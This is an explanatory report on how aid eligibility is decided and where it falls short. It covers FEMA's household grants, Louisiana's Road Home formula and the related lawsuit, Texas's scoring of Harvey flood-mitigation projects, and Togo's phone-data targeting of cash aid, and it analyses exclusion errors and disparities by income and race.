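| Award | Which losses qualify, up to the cap | Unclear |
| Appeal | Whether new evidence changes the decision | No, as far as the public rules show |

According to FEMA's *Individuals and Households Program Eligibility* (2023), software searches public records to check an applicant's identity, and the applicant answers questions based on their credit file or public records. Anyone who fails the questions cannot get expedited help until an inspection takes place or they send in identity documents. FEMA's *Occupancy/Ownership Mock Up Letter* adds that at least one household member must be a US citizen, a non-citizen national or a "qualified alien".

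Matching applications to records needs no machine learning. It is unclear whether FEMA's separate fraud screening uses any.

FEMA also used to rely on applicants' own assessments of their damage, and it can resume doing so at its discretion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants FEMA to have evidence supporting the policy before resuming it. Self-reports can be biased toward understating damage. In *FEMA Review Council Report* (2026), written for the advocacy group Texas Appleseed, Duffy and Sloan say that many people call a badly damaged home "habitable" because they are still living in it and have nowhere else to go.

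### How many applicants get money

GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (April 2026) gives figures for four recent disasters up to 30 September 2025. The approximate averages in the last column are the money divided by the number of approved applicants.

| Disaster | Applications | Approved | Share approved | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | 1,515,910 | 815,483 | 54% | $2,700 |
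| Hurricane Milton, 2024 | 1,078,702 | 300,891 | 28% | $2,900 |
| Los Angeles wildfires, 2025 | 274,663 | 35,027 | 13% | $4,600 |
| Texas floods, July 2025 | 10,645 | 3,752 | 35% | $10,700 |

These averages are far below the maximum. For disasters declared from October 2024, a household could receive up to $43,600 for housing and another $43,600 for other needs.

Approval rates were also low in earlier years. GAO found in an earlier report that FEMA judged almost 2 million of 4.4 million applicants eligible between 2016 and 2018. The average award was about $4,200 for homeowners and $1,700 for renters. Some difference is to be expected because renters do not have to repair the building. For disasters declared between January 2018 and November 2021, FEMA approved about 710,000 of 2.7 million applicants, or 26%, according to HSToday. After the 2020 wildfires, FEMA did not approve roughly 70%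 of claims in Oregon and 86% in California, according to an investigation by NPR and two partners (Michigan Public, 2021).

A refusal rate counts correct refusals as well as exclusion errors. Some applicants have full insurance or little damage, and local officials told GAO that many people seem to apply just to see whether they qualify. HSToday lists three common reasons for refusal from GAO's earlier report: insufficient damage, missing evidence of losses, and failure to make contact with the inspector. The last two have little to do with need. Someone staying with relatives in another town because their house is unlivable could easily miss the inspector.

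### Gaps by income and race

The best-known figures come from FEMA's internal analyses of 4.8 million registrations from 2014 to 2018. NPR obtained the analyses, and KPBS carried its report as *Why FEMA Aid Is Unavailable To Many Who Need It The Most* (2021). The poorest renters were 23% less likely to get housing help than renters with higher incomes, and the poorest homeowners got roughly half as much rebuilding money as homeowners with higher incomes. FEMA was also about twice as likely to refuse housing help to lower-income applicants because it deemed their damage "insufficient".

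The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Individual Assistance Grants for Disaster Survivors* also found that recipients in higher income brackets received larger awards on average, although more recipients were in lower brackets.

Larger homes cost more to repair, so a gap in average awards does not prove unfair treatment. Researchers told NPR that repair costs could not explain the gap among homeowners, but NPR's report gives no estimate for equally damaged homes. People without savings or insurance may apply for small losses that richer households would pay for themselves, which could explain the difference in "insufficient damage" refusals even if every inspector were fair.

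Controlling for damage is difficult because FEMA's record of it comes from the inspector. If inspectors underrate damage in poor neighbourhoods, an audit that compares homes with the same recorded damage will miss the error. Auditors of hospital triage have the same problem when they infer patients' needs from the tests that staff chose to order. An independent measure, such as floodwater depth, would be a better control.

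The evidence on race is weaker because FEMA had never systematically recorded applicants' race when NPR published its report. KPBS describes a 2019 study of Hurricane Harvey in Houston, which found that people in neighbourhoods with more racial minorities were less likely to receive grants. KPBS does not report whether the study adjusted for damage. *FEMA Disaster Aid Often Widens Racial Disparities* (2023), a press article filed as testimony in Vermont, cites research which found that in counties that suffered serious damage and received FEMA help, white residents later gained wealth while Black residents lost it. Wealth also depends on house prices, jobs and insurance, so this finding cannot show whether FEMA treated similar applications differently.

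There appear to be no published approval rates for disabled applicants. Most of the evidence about them concerns whether they can reach FEMA and complete an application.

### Damage thresholds and missing title deeds

A rule that treats every application alike can still exclude poor households more often. One example is FEMA's former threshold for direct housing, the trailers and other temporary homes it provides where rentals are scarce. A household needed at least $17,000 of damage to qualify until 2021, when FEMA changed the threshold to $12 of damage per square foot (FEMA, 2021).

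Under the old rule, a 2,400-square-foot house with $20,000 of damage qualified, but an 800-square-foot mobile home with $12,000 of damage did not. Under the new rule, the thresholds are $28,800 for the house and $9,600 for the mobile home, so only the mobile home qualifies. The change lowered the threshold for every home smaller than about 1,417 square feet. If the aim is to help people whose homes are unlivable, damage per square foot is probably a better proxy than total damage, though it still understates damage to homes built from cheap materials.

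Poor maintenance can cause a similar error. If a storm tears off half of a roof that was already due for replacement, the inspector may blame the damage on poor maintenance. An owner who could not afford to replace the roof before the storm then gets no help replacing it.

FEMA has also denied aid to people who could not prove that they owned or rented their homes. Timothy Dominique, a 62-year-old in Louisiana, was living in his late brother's house when Hurricane Laura struck in August 2020. Nobody had transferred the deed to him and he had no lease, so he qualified for neither repair money nor help with rent, KPBS reports. He slept on the street for months. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) says that FEMA's title requirement has barred many of the poorest survivors, including owners of mobile homes, since at least 1995.

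FEMA now accepts more kinds of proof of ownership. San Saba News' *Understanding FEMA's Eligibility Decision* lists a property tax bill, or a will together with a death certificate. An applicant who cannot get the usual papers, for example because the home was passed down without a will, may be able to sign a statement instead. The wording that *Documentation to Verify Ownership* gives for this statement covers legal owners, people with a lifetime right to live in the home, and people who pay no rent but are responsible for taxes or maintenance. Someone in Dominique's position might now qualify under the last category, if he knew about it.

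### FEMA's case for strict checks

According to a FEMA fact sheet, the law requires the agency to verify occupancy before it gives housing assistance, and ownership before it pays for repairs. FEMA therefore could not drop these checks, though it has some freedom over what counts as proof.

FEMA also has to guard against fraud. After a disaster, it receives many urgent claims from people it has never dealt with, and a thief with stolen personal details can apply from anywhere. Money paid to thieves is hard to recover, and public support for the programme may suffer if such cases become common.

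Automated checks can make the process faster as well as stricter. Hurricane Helene alone produced 1.5 million applications. Asking every applicant for documents would delay the whole queue. A records search that immediately confirms most people's identity and address frees staff for the difficult cases.

These reasons justify checking for fraud, but not necessarily the current checks. The NPR investigation found that the fraud-screening tools were also blocking genuine survivors. FEMA did not tell the reporters how many of the rejected wildfire claims it believed were fraudulent. Without that number, nobody outside the agency can tell how many honest applicants it refuses for each fraudulent one it stops. The FEMA Act, a reform bill in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, would have GAO assess identity theft and fraud in disaster aid.

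Keith Turi, then FEMA's assistant administrator for recovery, told NPR that the programmes provide "equal treatment to survivors, but that's not necessarily equal outcome." Craig Fugate, who led FEMA from 2009 to 2017, supports a means test as one response to unequal outcomes. FEMA does not consider income or savings when it sets housing awards, so a means test could direct more money to people who cannot pay for repairs themselves. But applicants would need to provide more documents, and some of the people the test is supposed to help are already excluded because of missing documents.

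### The 2024 reforms

FEMA rewrote many of its rules in FEMA's *Individual Assistance Program Equity* (2024), for disasters declared on or after 22 March 2024. A memo from FEMA (2024) calls the changes the largest in 20 years. As GAO and the Congressional Research Service describe them, the main ones were:

- Displaced people can get money up front for short-term housing.
- Applicants no longer have to seek a government loan before FEMA considers them for certain kinds of help.
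- People whose insurance payout exceeds FEMA's maximum award can still get help with losses it did not cover.
- Disabled people can get money for accessibility features that their home lacked before the disaster.
- FEMA relaxed the rule that a damaged part of the home must have worked before the disaster.
- Appeals and requests for continued housing help need less paperwork.

Several of these address errors that earlier audits found, but whether they reduced those errors is unknown. FEMA told GAO it expected to finish its own assessment by March 2026, but GAO's April 2026 report includes no findings from it, and none appear to be public.

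Approval rates have not obviously improved. FEMA approved about 40% of applications across the four recent disasters, against about 45% in 2016–2018 and 26% in 2018–2021. Rates for the four ranged from 13% to 54% under the same rules, so the kind of disaster evidently matters a great deal. A useful evaluation would compare similar households just before and just after the rules changed, and report results by income, disability and whether they own or rent.

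The reforms also did not stop people from misreading their letters. FEMA used to send almost 90% of applicants a letter headed "ASSISTANCE NOT APPROVED", according to The Gazette, and many took it as final when FEMA only wanted another document. FEMA revised the letter in 2022, but after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, letters asking for insurance papers again began with "assistance not approved", followed by "not currently approved" and then "no decision". FEMA rewrote them several times in 2024 and 2025. Applicants who give up after misreading a letter may never be counted as wrongly refused.

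### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 rules largely remain, in a policy guide that FEMA amended in July 2025, but getting help with an application has become harder for some people. In June 2025 FEMA stopped sending staff door to door, saying that these teams produced less than 2% of registrations. That is consistent with GAO's data, which attribute about 52,000 of 2.9 million applications to the teams. But officials in one state told GAO that the visits helped people who could not easily reach a recovery centre, including older and disabled people and those without a phone or internet access. So although the teams produced few applications overall, they could have produced a large share of those from people who would not otherwise have applied.

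After the Texas floods of July 2025, up to 84% of calls to FEMA's telephone line went unanswered on the worst day, and average waits reached about an hour. FEMA had cut its extra call capacity by about half earlier in the year. It had answered 99% of calls during the Los Angeles fires that January. In June 2025, FEMA added an online tracker that shows applicants which documents they still need to send.

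In May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump recommended replacing the current mix of grants with a single payment for people whose homes are uninhabitable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). Duffy and Sloan report that the proposal would cap payments for homeowners at 15% of the home's assessed value, up to $150,000, and payments for tenants at three months' fair market rent.

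A single payment would be simpler and probably faster. But the cap uses house value as a proxy for need, so it rises with the value of the home, although owners of cheaper homes tend to need more help. Suppose two uninsured families each face $40,000 of repairs, one on a $1 million home and the other on a $150,000 home. The first family could receive the full $40,000, but the second only $22,500. The present housing cap, which Duffy and Sloan put at $44,800, would allow $40,000 for both.

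The habitability rule could exclude even more people, since only 34.3% of applicants after the 2025 Texas floods described their homes as uninhabitable or destroyed. Much of the plan would need legislation. As of May 2026, the FEMA Act, which differs from the plan, had passed a House committee but had no companion bill in the Senate.

It has also become harder to predict whether households can apply at all. *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) reports that states do not know what federal support to expect. *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) describes an Associated Press analysis that found that approvals had slowed and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states.

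FEMA also refused aid to individuals in Republican-led Texas after floods in July 2026, which damaged 2,944 homes and small businesses by the state's count. The state appealed on 27 October, the day the president promised more money at a campaign rally, according to *Trump says more FEMA aid is coming to Texas after 2026 floods* (Foxhall, 2026). *Texas wins FEMA appeal* (Rains, 2026) reports that the appeal had succeeded by 30 October.

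### When the money comes too late

The decision on Texas's appeal came about three days after the state filed it, but more than three months after the floods. Until then, no household could get a FEMA grant for its losses.

A family may not be able to wait that long. Fair market rent for a two-bedroom home in Galveston is $1,573 a month, according to Duffy and Sloan's figures. A family with $3,000 in savings that has to rent while its home is unsafe will use up those savings in less than two months, or sooner if it is still paying a mortgage. It may then fall behind on payments, move back into a dangerous house or leave the area. A grant that arrives in the fourth month can pay for repairs but does not undo an eviction or foreclosure.

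Donnie and Stephen Speight waited much longer for adequate help. Hurricane Laura put a tree through the bedroom ceiling of their mobile home in Louisiana. Stephen was seriously ill and relied on electrical equipment to breathe and get out of bed. KPBS reports that FEMA gave the couple $1,200 for the roof, about half what a contractor would charge, and $449 for a generator, although the cheapest one Donnie could find cost $900. They lived with the hole all winter. Stephen died in March 2021, and Donnie does not blame the hurricane's aftermath for his death. About ten months after the storm, when debt collectors were already threatening to take her land, she unexpectedly received another $10,000.

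No published figures appear to compare how long household appeals take with how soon applicants lose their homes. Population figures are only suggestive. About 7% of residents left Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, when two hurricanes hit the city, but this doesn't show how many would have stayed if FEMA had paid them promptly. An audit could collect the missing data by recording whether each successful appellant still lived at the damaged address when the money arrived.

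FEMA can use the alert threshold to decide which payments should wait for checks. It should pay at once if the probability that an applicant is eligible exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the loss from paying someone ineligible and L is the harm of making an eligible family wait. If a first payment of $1,500 prevents an eviction that would do $15,000 of harm, the threshold is 1,500 / 16,500, or about 9%. For a $40,000 repair grant, if waiting a month for an inspection does $2,000 of harm, the threshold is 40,000 / 42,000, or about 95%. With these invented numbers, FEMA should pay for emergency housing on fairly weak evidence and inspect the house before it pays for repairs.

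The up-front payments introduced in 2024 move in this direction. The identity rule works against it, because applicants who fail the credit-file questions lose access to expedited help, where delay matters most. The rule could still be justified if nearly all of these applicants were identity thieves. FEMA could test this by publishing how many of them later prove who they are.

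## Rebuilding formulas in Louisiana and Texas

FEMA's grants to households are too small to rebuild most badly damaged homes. After some of the worst disasters, Congress has sent much larger sums to the states through the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Each state writes a plan for dividing the money and submits the plan to HUD for approval. Louisiana's plan after Hurricane Katrina and Texas's after Hurricane Harvey both relied on published formulas that staff could apply without machine learning. Both plans led to accusations of racial discrimination.

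### The lower of value and repair cost

Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed or severely damaged about 123,000 owner-occupied homes in Louisiana in 2005. The state's Road Home programme paid owners to rebuild, and by March 2011 it had given 117,744 of them almost $8 billion. Judge Williams (2011), in *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD*, describes how the state calculated each grant:

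1. Take the lower of the home's value before the storm and the cost of repairing it.
2. Subtract any money from insurance or FEMA.
3. If the owner had no insurance, subtract a 30% penalty.
4. Pay the result, up to $150,000.

Suppose two houses each need $120,000 of repairs. One was worth $60,000 before the storm and the other $150,000. Before deductions, the second owner gets the full $120,000, but the first, who is probably poorer, gets only $60,000, half the cost of the repairs.

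The deductions could make the shortfall much larger. ProPublica reports that the programme put the damage to Almarie Ford's New Orleans home at $297,000 and its value before the damage at $150,000. She had received about $146,500 from insurance. The state subtracted that from the value of the house, so her grant was $3,468 and she was left about $147,000 short. If the state had subtracted the insurance from the repair bill and then applied the cap, she would have received $150,000.

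In 2007 the state added a supplement for households earning up to 80% of the area's median income. The state first capped it at $50,000, which would bring the first owner in the example to $110,000. It removed the cap in October 2009, so the same owner could get the full $120,000. An owner who earned slightly too much for the supplement still got $60,000.

### How house value entered the formula

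The cap came out of negotiations over how much federal money Louisiana would get. State officials wanted at least $14 billion, while leaders in Congress and the White House worried about cost and corruption. According to a second ProPublica article, using pre-storm value was a way to limit spending. Don Powell, who coordinated Gulf Coast rebuilding for President George W. Bush, indicated that nobody discussed whether it would affect people unequally.

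Officials in Louisiana knew when they approved the formula that some owners would get more help than others, but they expected a programme of affordable loans to fill the gaps. The loans never became available. The formula paid a larger share of repairs for people with expensive houses as a side effect of a spending limit, and none of the officials seems to have argued for that priority.

The case for the cap is reasonable, but it assumes that a family can buy a house similar to its damaged one. Spending $120,000 on repairs looks wasteful if a similar house costs $60,000, and taxpayers may object to leaving an owner better off than before the storm. But most of New Orleans had flooded and housing was scarce, so an owner with $60,000 might be unable either to repair the old home or to replace it.

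A limited budget did not require a value cap either. The two grants in the example total $180,000, which is 75% of the combined repair cost. Paying 75% of each bill would cost the same and give each owner $90,000. Both families would then be $30,000 short, which might leave two houses unfinished instead of one, but a family is more likely to find $30,000 than $60,000.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

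In November 2008, fair housing groups and Black homeowners sued HUD and the head of Louisiana's recovery agency on behalf of more than 20,000 families, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD*. They alleged disparate impact, under which a rule that never mentions race can still be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without good enough reason. About 93% of Black-owned homes in New Orleans were worth less than $150,000, compared with 55% of White-owned homes.

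Their main evidence was a 2008 study by PolicyLink, a non-profit. It found that after grants and insurance, Black recipients were on average $39,082 short of what they needed to rebuild, compared with $30,863 for White recipients.

In 2010 District Judge Henry Kennedy found that the claim was likely to succeed. He refused to freeze the programme's remaining money because the state was immune from claims over grants it had already paid. But in August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order Granting Second Motion for Plaintiffs* (2010) barred the state from using home values in future awards. By then the order could help at most 141 Black applicants in New Orleans.

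The appeals court reversed that order in 2011. Williams reasoned that almost any formula contains an element that disadvantages some group somewhere, so the plaintiffs had to show harm from the whole formula across the whole state. PolicyLink's study also predated the removal of the $50,000 limit. Williams called the shortfall a "completely artificial metric" and noted that Black recipients had received larger grants on average than White recipients. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so no court issued a final ruling on whether the formula was discriminatory.

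Both sides' figures can be right, because Black recipients could get more money and still have larger unpaid rebuilding costs. For a programme meant to get people back into their homes, unpaid costs are the better measure of equity. Williams had a point, however, that these costs also depend on the size of the house and whether the owner had bought insurance.

The parties settled in July 2011. HUD's *Approximately 1,300 homeowners in four parishes to receive $62 million* (2011) says the money was for owners who had not yet managed to repair and reoccupy their homes. This excluded people who had gone into debt to finish repairs. ProPublica found that fewer than 500 people received anything. The state itself estimated that the value cap had cost 25,000 New Orleans homeowners $1.2 billion, about 19 times the settlement.

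HUD later banned states from using its disaster recovery grants to compensate owners for losses, so home values no longer affect these grants. The 2026 proposal to cap FEMA payments at a share of a home's assessed value would give home values a similar role in FEMA's programme.

### Shortfalls by neighbourhood

ProPublica and two Louisiana news organisations later analysed 91,771 rebuilding grants. They measured equity by the share of rebuilding costs that Road Home, FEMA and insurance did not cover. In New Orleans, owners in areas with a median income of $15,000 or less had to pay 30% themselves, compared with 20% in areas above $75,000.

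Two neighbourhoods with similar post-war houses and similar flooding show how the cap contributed:

| | Lakeview | Gentilly Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Residents before the storm | Almost all White | More than two-thirds Black |
| Average home value | $326,000 | $121,000 |
| Average repair cost | $286,000 | $203,000 |
| Share of repair cost covered | 83% | 73% |

The analysis answers two of the appeals court's objections by showing that the gap between rich and poor areas was similar across the state and remained after the supplements. The supplements raised the share of damage covered in poor, mostly nonwhite parts of New Orleans from about 51% to 70%, still less than in even the poorest White areas. ProPublica overstates the court's position when it reports that the judges found the gap had been eliminated. Williams wrote only that the larger supplements cast "grave doubt" on the claim.

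Part of the gap between rich and poor areas arose because low-income households had less insurance and the programme penalised those with none. The state's $1.2 billion estimate better isolates the effect of the value cap.

The irreversible harm here is permanent displacement, which is much harder to trace to the formula. Shelterforce (2015) describes a house in the Lower Ninth Ward that needed $199,461 of repairs but was valued at $62,000, and calls the formula the biggest reason for the area's slow recovery. Langston (2025), in *Our City Forgot Us Once Again*, also blames the programme for keeping Black residents from returning. The formula probably kept some families away, but the Lower Ninth also suffered the worst damage from the levee failures.

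In St. Bernard Parish, which was mostly White and working-class, more than 76% of owners had damage that was not fully covered, the highest share in the state. ProPublica reports that an estimated 6,500 residents moved across Lake Pontchartrain. They left within a year of the storm, when Road Home had barely begun, so the size of their grants cannot be the main reason they moved.

### How Texas scored flood projects

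Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area in 2017. HUD later gave Texas about $4.3 billion for mitigation, meaning projects that reduce damage from future disasters, such as better drainage. The Texas General Land Office, which manages the state's disaster grants, put about $2.1 billion of this into a competition between local governments in areas that Harvey had hit. The first round was worth about $1 billion, and staff scored each application out of 105:

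| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Benefit to people on low or moderate incomes | 20 |
| Management capacity | 15 |
| Cost per person who benefits | 15 |
| Share of the applicant's population that benefits | 10 |
| Disaster risk in the county | 10 |
| Social vulnerability | 10 |
| Property value per resident | 10 |
| Project type is in a local plan | 5 |
| Money from other sources | 5 |
| Mitigation and resilience measures | 5 |

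The highest-scoring applications did not always win funding, because the state divided the money into two equal pools. One was for the areas HUD had designated as most impacted, which had 8.1 million residents, and the other was for 29 more counties with 1.1 million residents. HUD's *Letter Finding Noncompliance with Title VI and Section 109* (2022) calculates that this made $62 available per resident in the most impacted areas and $458 per resident in the other counties.

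The criterion for the share of the population that benefits also favoured small places. Its formula was:

points = 10 × people who benefit / population of the applicant

The town of Iola proposed a project for all 379 of its residents and got 10 points. Houston, with about 2.3 million people, proposed one for 8,845 residents of Kashmere Gardens, a historically Black neighbourhood. Under the formula, this project earns about 0.04 points, although HUD's letter lists 0.37. The largest grant allowed, $100 million, could have helped about 62,000 people at the average cost of the winning projects, which would have earned Houston less than 0.3 points.

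### Why Houston got nothing

When Texas announced the awards in May 2021, neither Houston nor the government of Harris County, which contains most of the city, received any money. Four smaller jurisdictions in the county won $90 million, which was 9% of the total, although the county had 51% of the eligible population.

The separate pools were one reason. An application from the most-impacted areas needed at least 78 points to win, but one from the other counties needed only 65.27. Sixty-four applications from the most-impacted areas scored between those figures and got nothing. HUD found that with a single pool, the Harris County Flood Control District would have won funding for a project.

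Houston's choice of projects also mattered. HUD's *Letter of Determination and Finding of Compliance*, which closed the case in 2026, notes that the Kashmere Gardens project would have cost $94 million, or more than $10,000 per person, about six times the average for winning projects. Even with all 10 points for population share, it would barely have reached the minimum score of 65 and would still have lost. Pasadena, another city in Harris County, won with a project costing about $959 per person.

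Of 67 applications from jurisdictions with more than 100,000 people, only Pasadena's succeeded. The letter cites this one success as evidence that large, mostly nonwhite cities could win. Houston could have chosen cheaper projects, but the rules also made it very hard for any large city to win.

### The discrimination finding and its reversal

In March 2022 HUD found that the separate pools and the population criterion discriminated by race and national origin. HUD measured equity by the money each group's areas could compete for, which averaged $125 per White resident, $105 per Hispanic resident and $90 per Black resident. It also found that the rules worked against the programme's purpose. Of the failed applications from the most-impacted areas, 77% had a disaster risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10, while 75% of the winning applications from the other counties scored 2 or 5.

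The state replied that HUD had approved its plan and let it decide where to spend half of the money. It also argued that HUD should have counted two smaller competitions that used the same criteria. Across all three competitions, about 1.2 million of the 1.5 million people who benefited were not White. In a letter to the Justice Department, the Texas General Land Office (2025) rejected HUD's claim that the state had no good reason to reserve half of the Harvey money for the other counties.

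A reserve for rural counties is defensible because small towns could otherwise lose every competition for funds to big cities with more staff. But the reserve was 50% of the money, and one proportional to population would have been about 12%.

After protests in 2021, the state cancelled the second round and proposed giving $750 million directly to Harris County. The Texas Tribune found that the state's revised plan for another $1.2 billion still sent a disproportionate amount to whiter inland counties with less risk.

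In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, HUD also found that the discrimination was intentional. It referred the case to the Justice Department, as The Texas Tribune's *Feds refer Texas' Harvey funding discrimination case to Justice Department* (2025) reports. HUD withdrew the referral a month later, under the Trump administration. On 28 January 2026, it closed the case and rescinded both findings.

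The closing letter relies on the Road Home ruling and argues that HUD wrongly singled out two features of one competition, ignored the $750 million and never compared the people who benefited with the eligible population. The last criticism is fair. The evidence of intent was also weak, since the state had exempted Houston and Harris County from the management capacity criterion to help their scores.

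But there may be a shortfall for Black residents that isn't visible in the state's combined figures. Black, Asian, Pacific Islander, Native American and other non-Hispanic minority residents together made up about 14% of those who benefited, while Black residents alone were 13.5% of the population of the eligible counties. Black residents therefore got less than their share unless almost none of the others benefited. The evidence that the rules moved money away from the places with the highest risk also stands, regardless of the law on race.

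The complainants can still sue. One of them, Texas Housers (2026), says it will keep pursuing the case but reports that HUD has proposed to stop using disparate impact in fair housing enforcement.

Harris County has struggled to spend its federal flood money in time. Groogan (2026), in *Texas GLO chief warns Harris County likely to lose massive flood control*, reported in June that nearly $1 billion was at risk. In September HUD granted a final one-year extension, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Harris County granted one-year extension to continue Hurricane Harvey projects*. The delays somewhat support the state's argument that it had to consider whether applicants could complete their projects as well as how much risk they faced.

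### Property value as a proxy for need

Road Home capped its estimate of an owner's need at the home's value. That value measures how much wealth a flood can destroy, but need depends on the repair bill and how much of it the family can pay. Value also depends heavily on the neighbourhood. James Perry, who led the New Orleans fair housing group, told ProPublica about two nearly identical brick houses, each with more than $200,000 of damage. The owner in a White neighbourhood got $150,000, and the owner in a Black neighbourhood got $90,000.

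Cost-benefit analysis has the same problem if planners count the benefit of flood protection as the dollars of damage it prevents. Suppose one project would prevent $10 million of damage in a neighbourhood where households earn the national median income, and another, at the same cost, would prevent $6 million of damage where households earn half as much. The first has the larger benefit in dollars, but the second may prevent more hardship, because losing a dollar usually hurts a poor household more.

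Distributional weights are a way to include this difference. An analyst multiplies each household's gains and losses by:

weight = (median income / household income)^1.4

The exponent sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. With an exponent of 0, a dollar counts the same at every income. With 1.4, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for a household with half the median income as for one at the median. The second project's benefit is then worth about $15.8 million, so it ranks above the first.

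Road Home's shortfalls were also more unequal when measured against income. As a share of repair costs, the shortfall in the poorest areas was one and a half times that in the richest. But covering it would have taken more than five times as many months of average pay in the poorest areas as in the richest (more than 43 months compared with less than 8).

One objection to weights is that the exponent is a value judgement, and officials could choose it to get the result they want. Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 raises the weight in the example from 2 to 4. But leaving out weights is also a value judgement, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

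Economists also object that weights can justify waste. At a weight of 2.6, a project that spends $1 of public money to produce 40 cents of benefit for a household on half the median income passes a cost-benefit test. They say it would be better to choose the projects with the largest total benefit and help poor people with cash. This is a good argument about dams and regulations, provided the cash is actually paid, but it is much weaker for rebuilding grants, which are themselves a way of giving people money.

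Income can also be a poor measure of what a household can afford. A retired couple may have a low income but large savings, and checking both would delay payments.

In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The revision let agencies use weights and suggested the exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but does not recommend weighting the results.

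## Cash aid targeted by phone and satellite data

Many poorer countries have no records that show who is poor, so governments and charities there have begun to estimate need by applying machine learning to satellite images and phone records.

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, targeted cash aid this way during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its last census dated from 2011 and did not record wealth. In April 2020 the government launched a cash programme called Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), which paid about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, Lomé, based on the occupation listed in the voter register. Later that year it worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, to extend the programme to the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers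 helped choose the recipients and how well the method worked.

### From satellite images to phone records

The government first used wealth estimates from satellite images to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Researchers had already trained a model on household surveys from neighbouring countries to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, and averaging the squares gave an estimate for each canton. Where household survey data were available, the estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption (1 would be a perfect match).

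The second step was to find the poorest people in those cantons. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone. A formula estimated their daily consumption from their answers about possessions and household members. A machine-learning model was then trained to predict that estimate from about 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of contacts, calls at night and mobile money transfers. The model scored every subscriber in the country from records with disguised phone numbers. According to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, people qualified if the model estimated their consumption at less than $1.25 a day.

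Much of the model's predictive power came from where people made their calls. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey estimates, and a version that used only location reached 0.35.

### How many poor people the model missed

The programme had enough money for 29% of people in the chosen cantons, so Aiken and colleagues counted an exclusion error whenever a method failed to select someone in the poorest 29%. They compared methods for the rural programme and for an imaginary national one:

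| Method | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
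| Survey score from a complete registry | Not tested | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The phone model made fewer exclusion errors than choosing the poorest cantons, by 21% in the rural programme and 4% nationally. It made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full registry of households, but Togo had no such registry, so the government could not have used those methods at the time.

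The model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people and was only modestly better than the best simple rule. In the national simulation, the phone model did slightly worse than a rule that put farm workers first, which a clerk could have applied using the voter register.

The rural figures also depend on an imperfect measure of poverty. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the "true" poor are the people with the lowest consumption as estimated by a formula from their survey answers. That formula explains only 48% of the variation in actual consumption. The national figures are a better guide to poverty because they use measured consumption.

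Paying everyone would avoid these errors, but Novissi's $4 million would have given each of the 154,238 registrants only about $26. Aiken and colleagues assumed that the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of consumption, so it is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much, a much steeper weighting than the White House briefly recommended. On that assumption, every method they tested did more good than equal payments, provided the number of recipients was well chosen.

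### The fairness checks

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the model ranked some groups as richer or poorer than they were. It was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and the differences by ethnicity, religion, age and household type were small. They also compared the share of each group that each method selected with the share that was poor. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest mismatches, probably because ethnic groups are concentrated in particular regions.

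These reassuring results cover only household heads whose phone numbers matched the operators' records (4,171 of the 6,171 households surveyed). Households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. The check therefore left out many of the people most likely to need the money. It also could not detect errors affecting wives or adult children. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022), a separate study of the Togo data, found that accuracy differed between regions.

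Among rural adults, 71% of men but 33% of women owned a phone. Someone without one could put their own SIM card in a borrowed phone, but the model needed a history of calls or texts from that card. A programme can therefore reach far fewer women even if its model treats women and men alike once it has their records.

### Who was invisible

The model could select only people who had already passed several other tests:

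| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Be registered to vote | 83–98% of adults |
| Have a phone | 50% of rural adults, 65% nationally |
| Have used the SIM card recently | 72–97% of registrants |
| Try to register | About 40% of voters in the chosen cantons |
| Complete the registration | 72% of those who tried |

People registered through a short text menu, but this required basic reading and took an average of four attempts. About 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent calls or texts. Some people had probably bought a card just to apply, so the model had no history to score for them.

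These steps overlap, so multiplying all the shares together would overstate the losses, but a rough estimate is still useful. If 40% of poor voters tried to register and 72% of those succeeded, 29% of poor voters were assessed by the model. The model correctly identified 61% of the poor people who had registered, so about 18% would have been paid. A perfect model would have raised this to only 29%. Registering every poor subscriber and keeping the same imperfect model would have raised it to about 47%, though paying them all would have cost more. Help with registration could therefore have done more than a better model.

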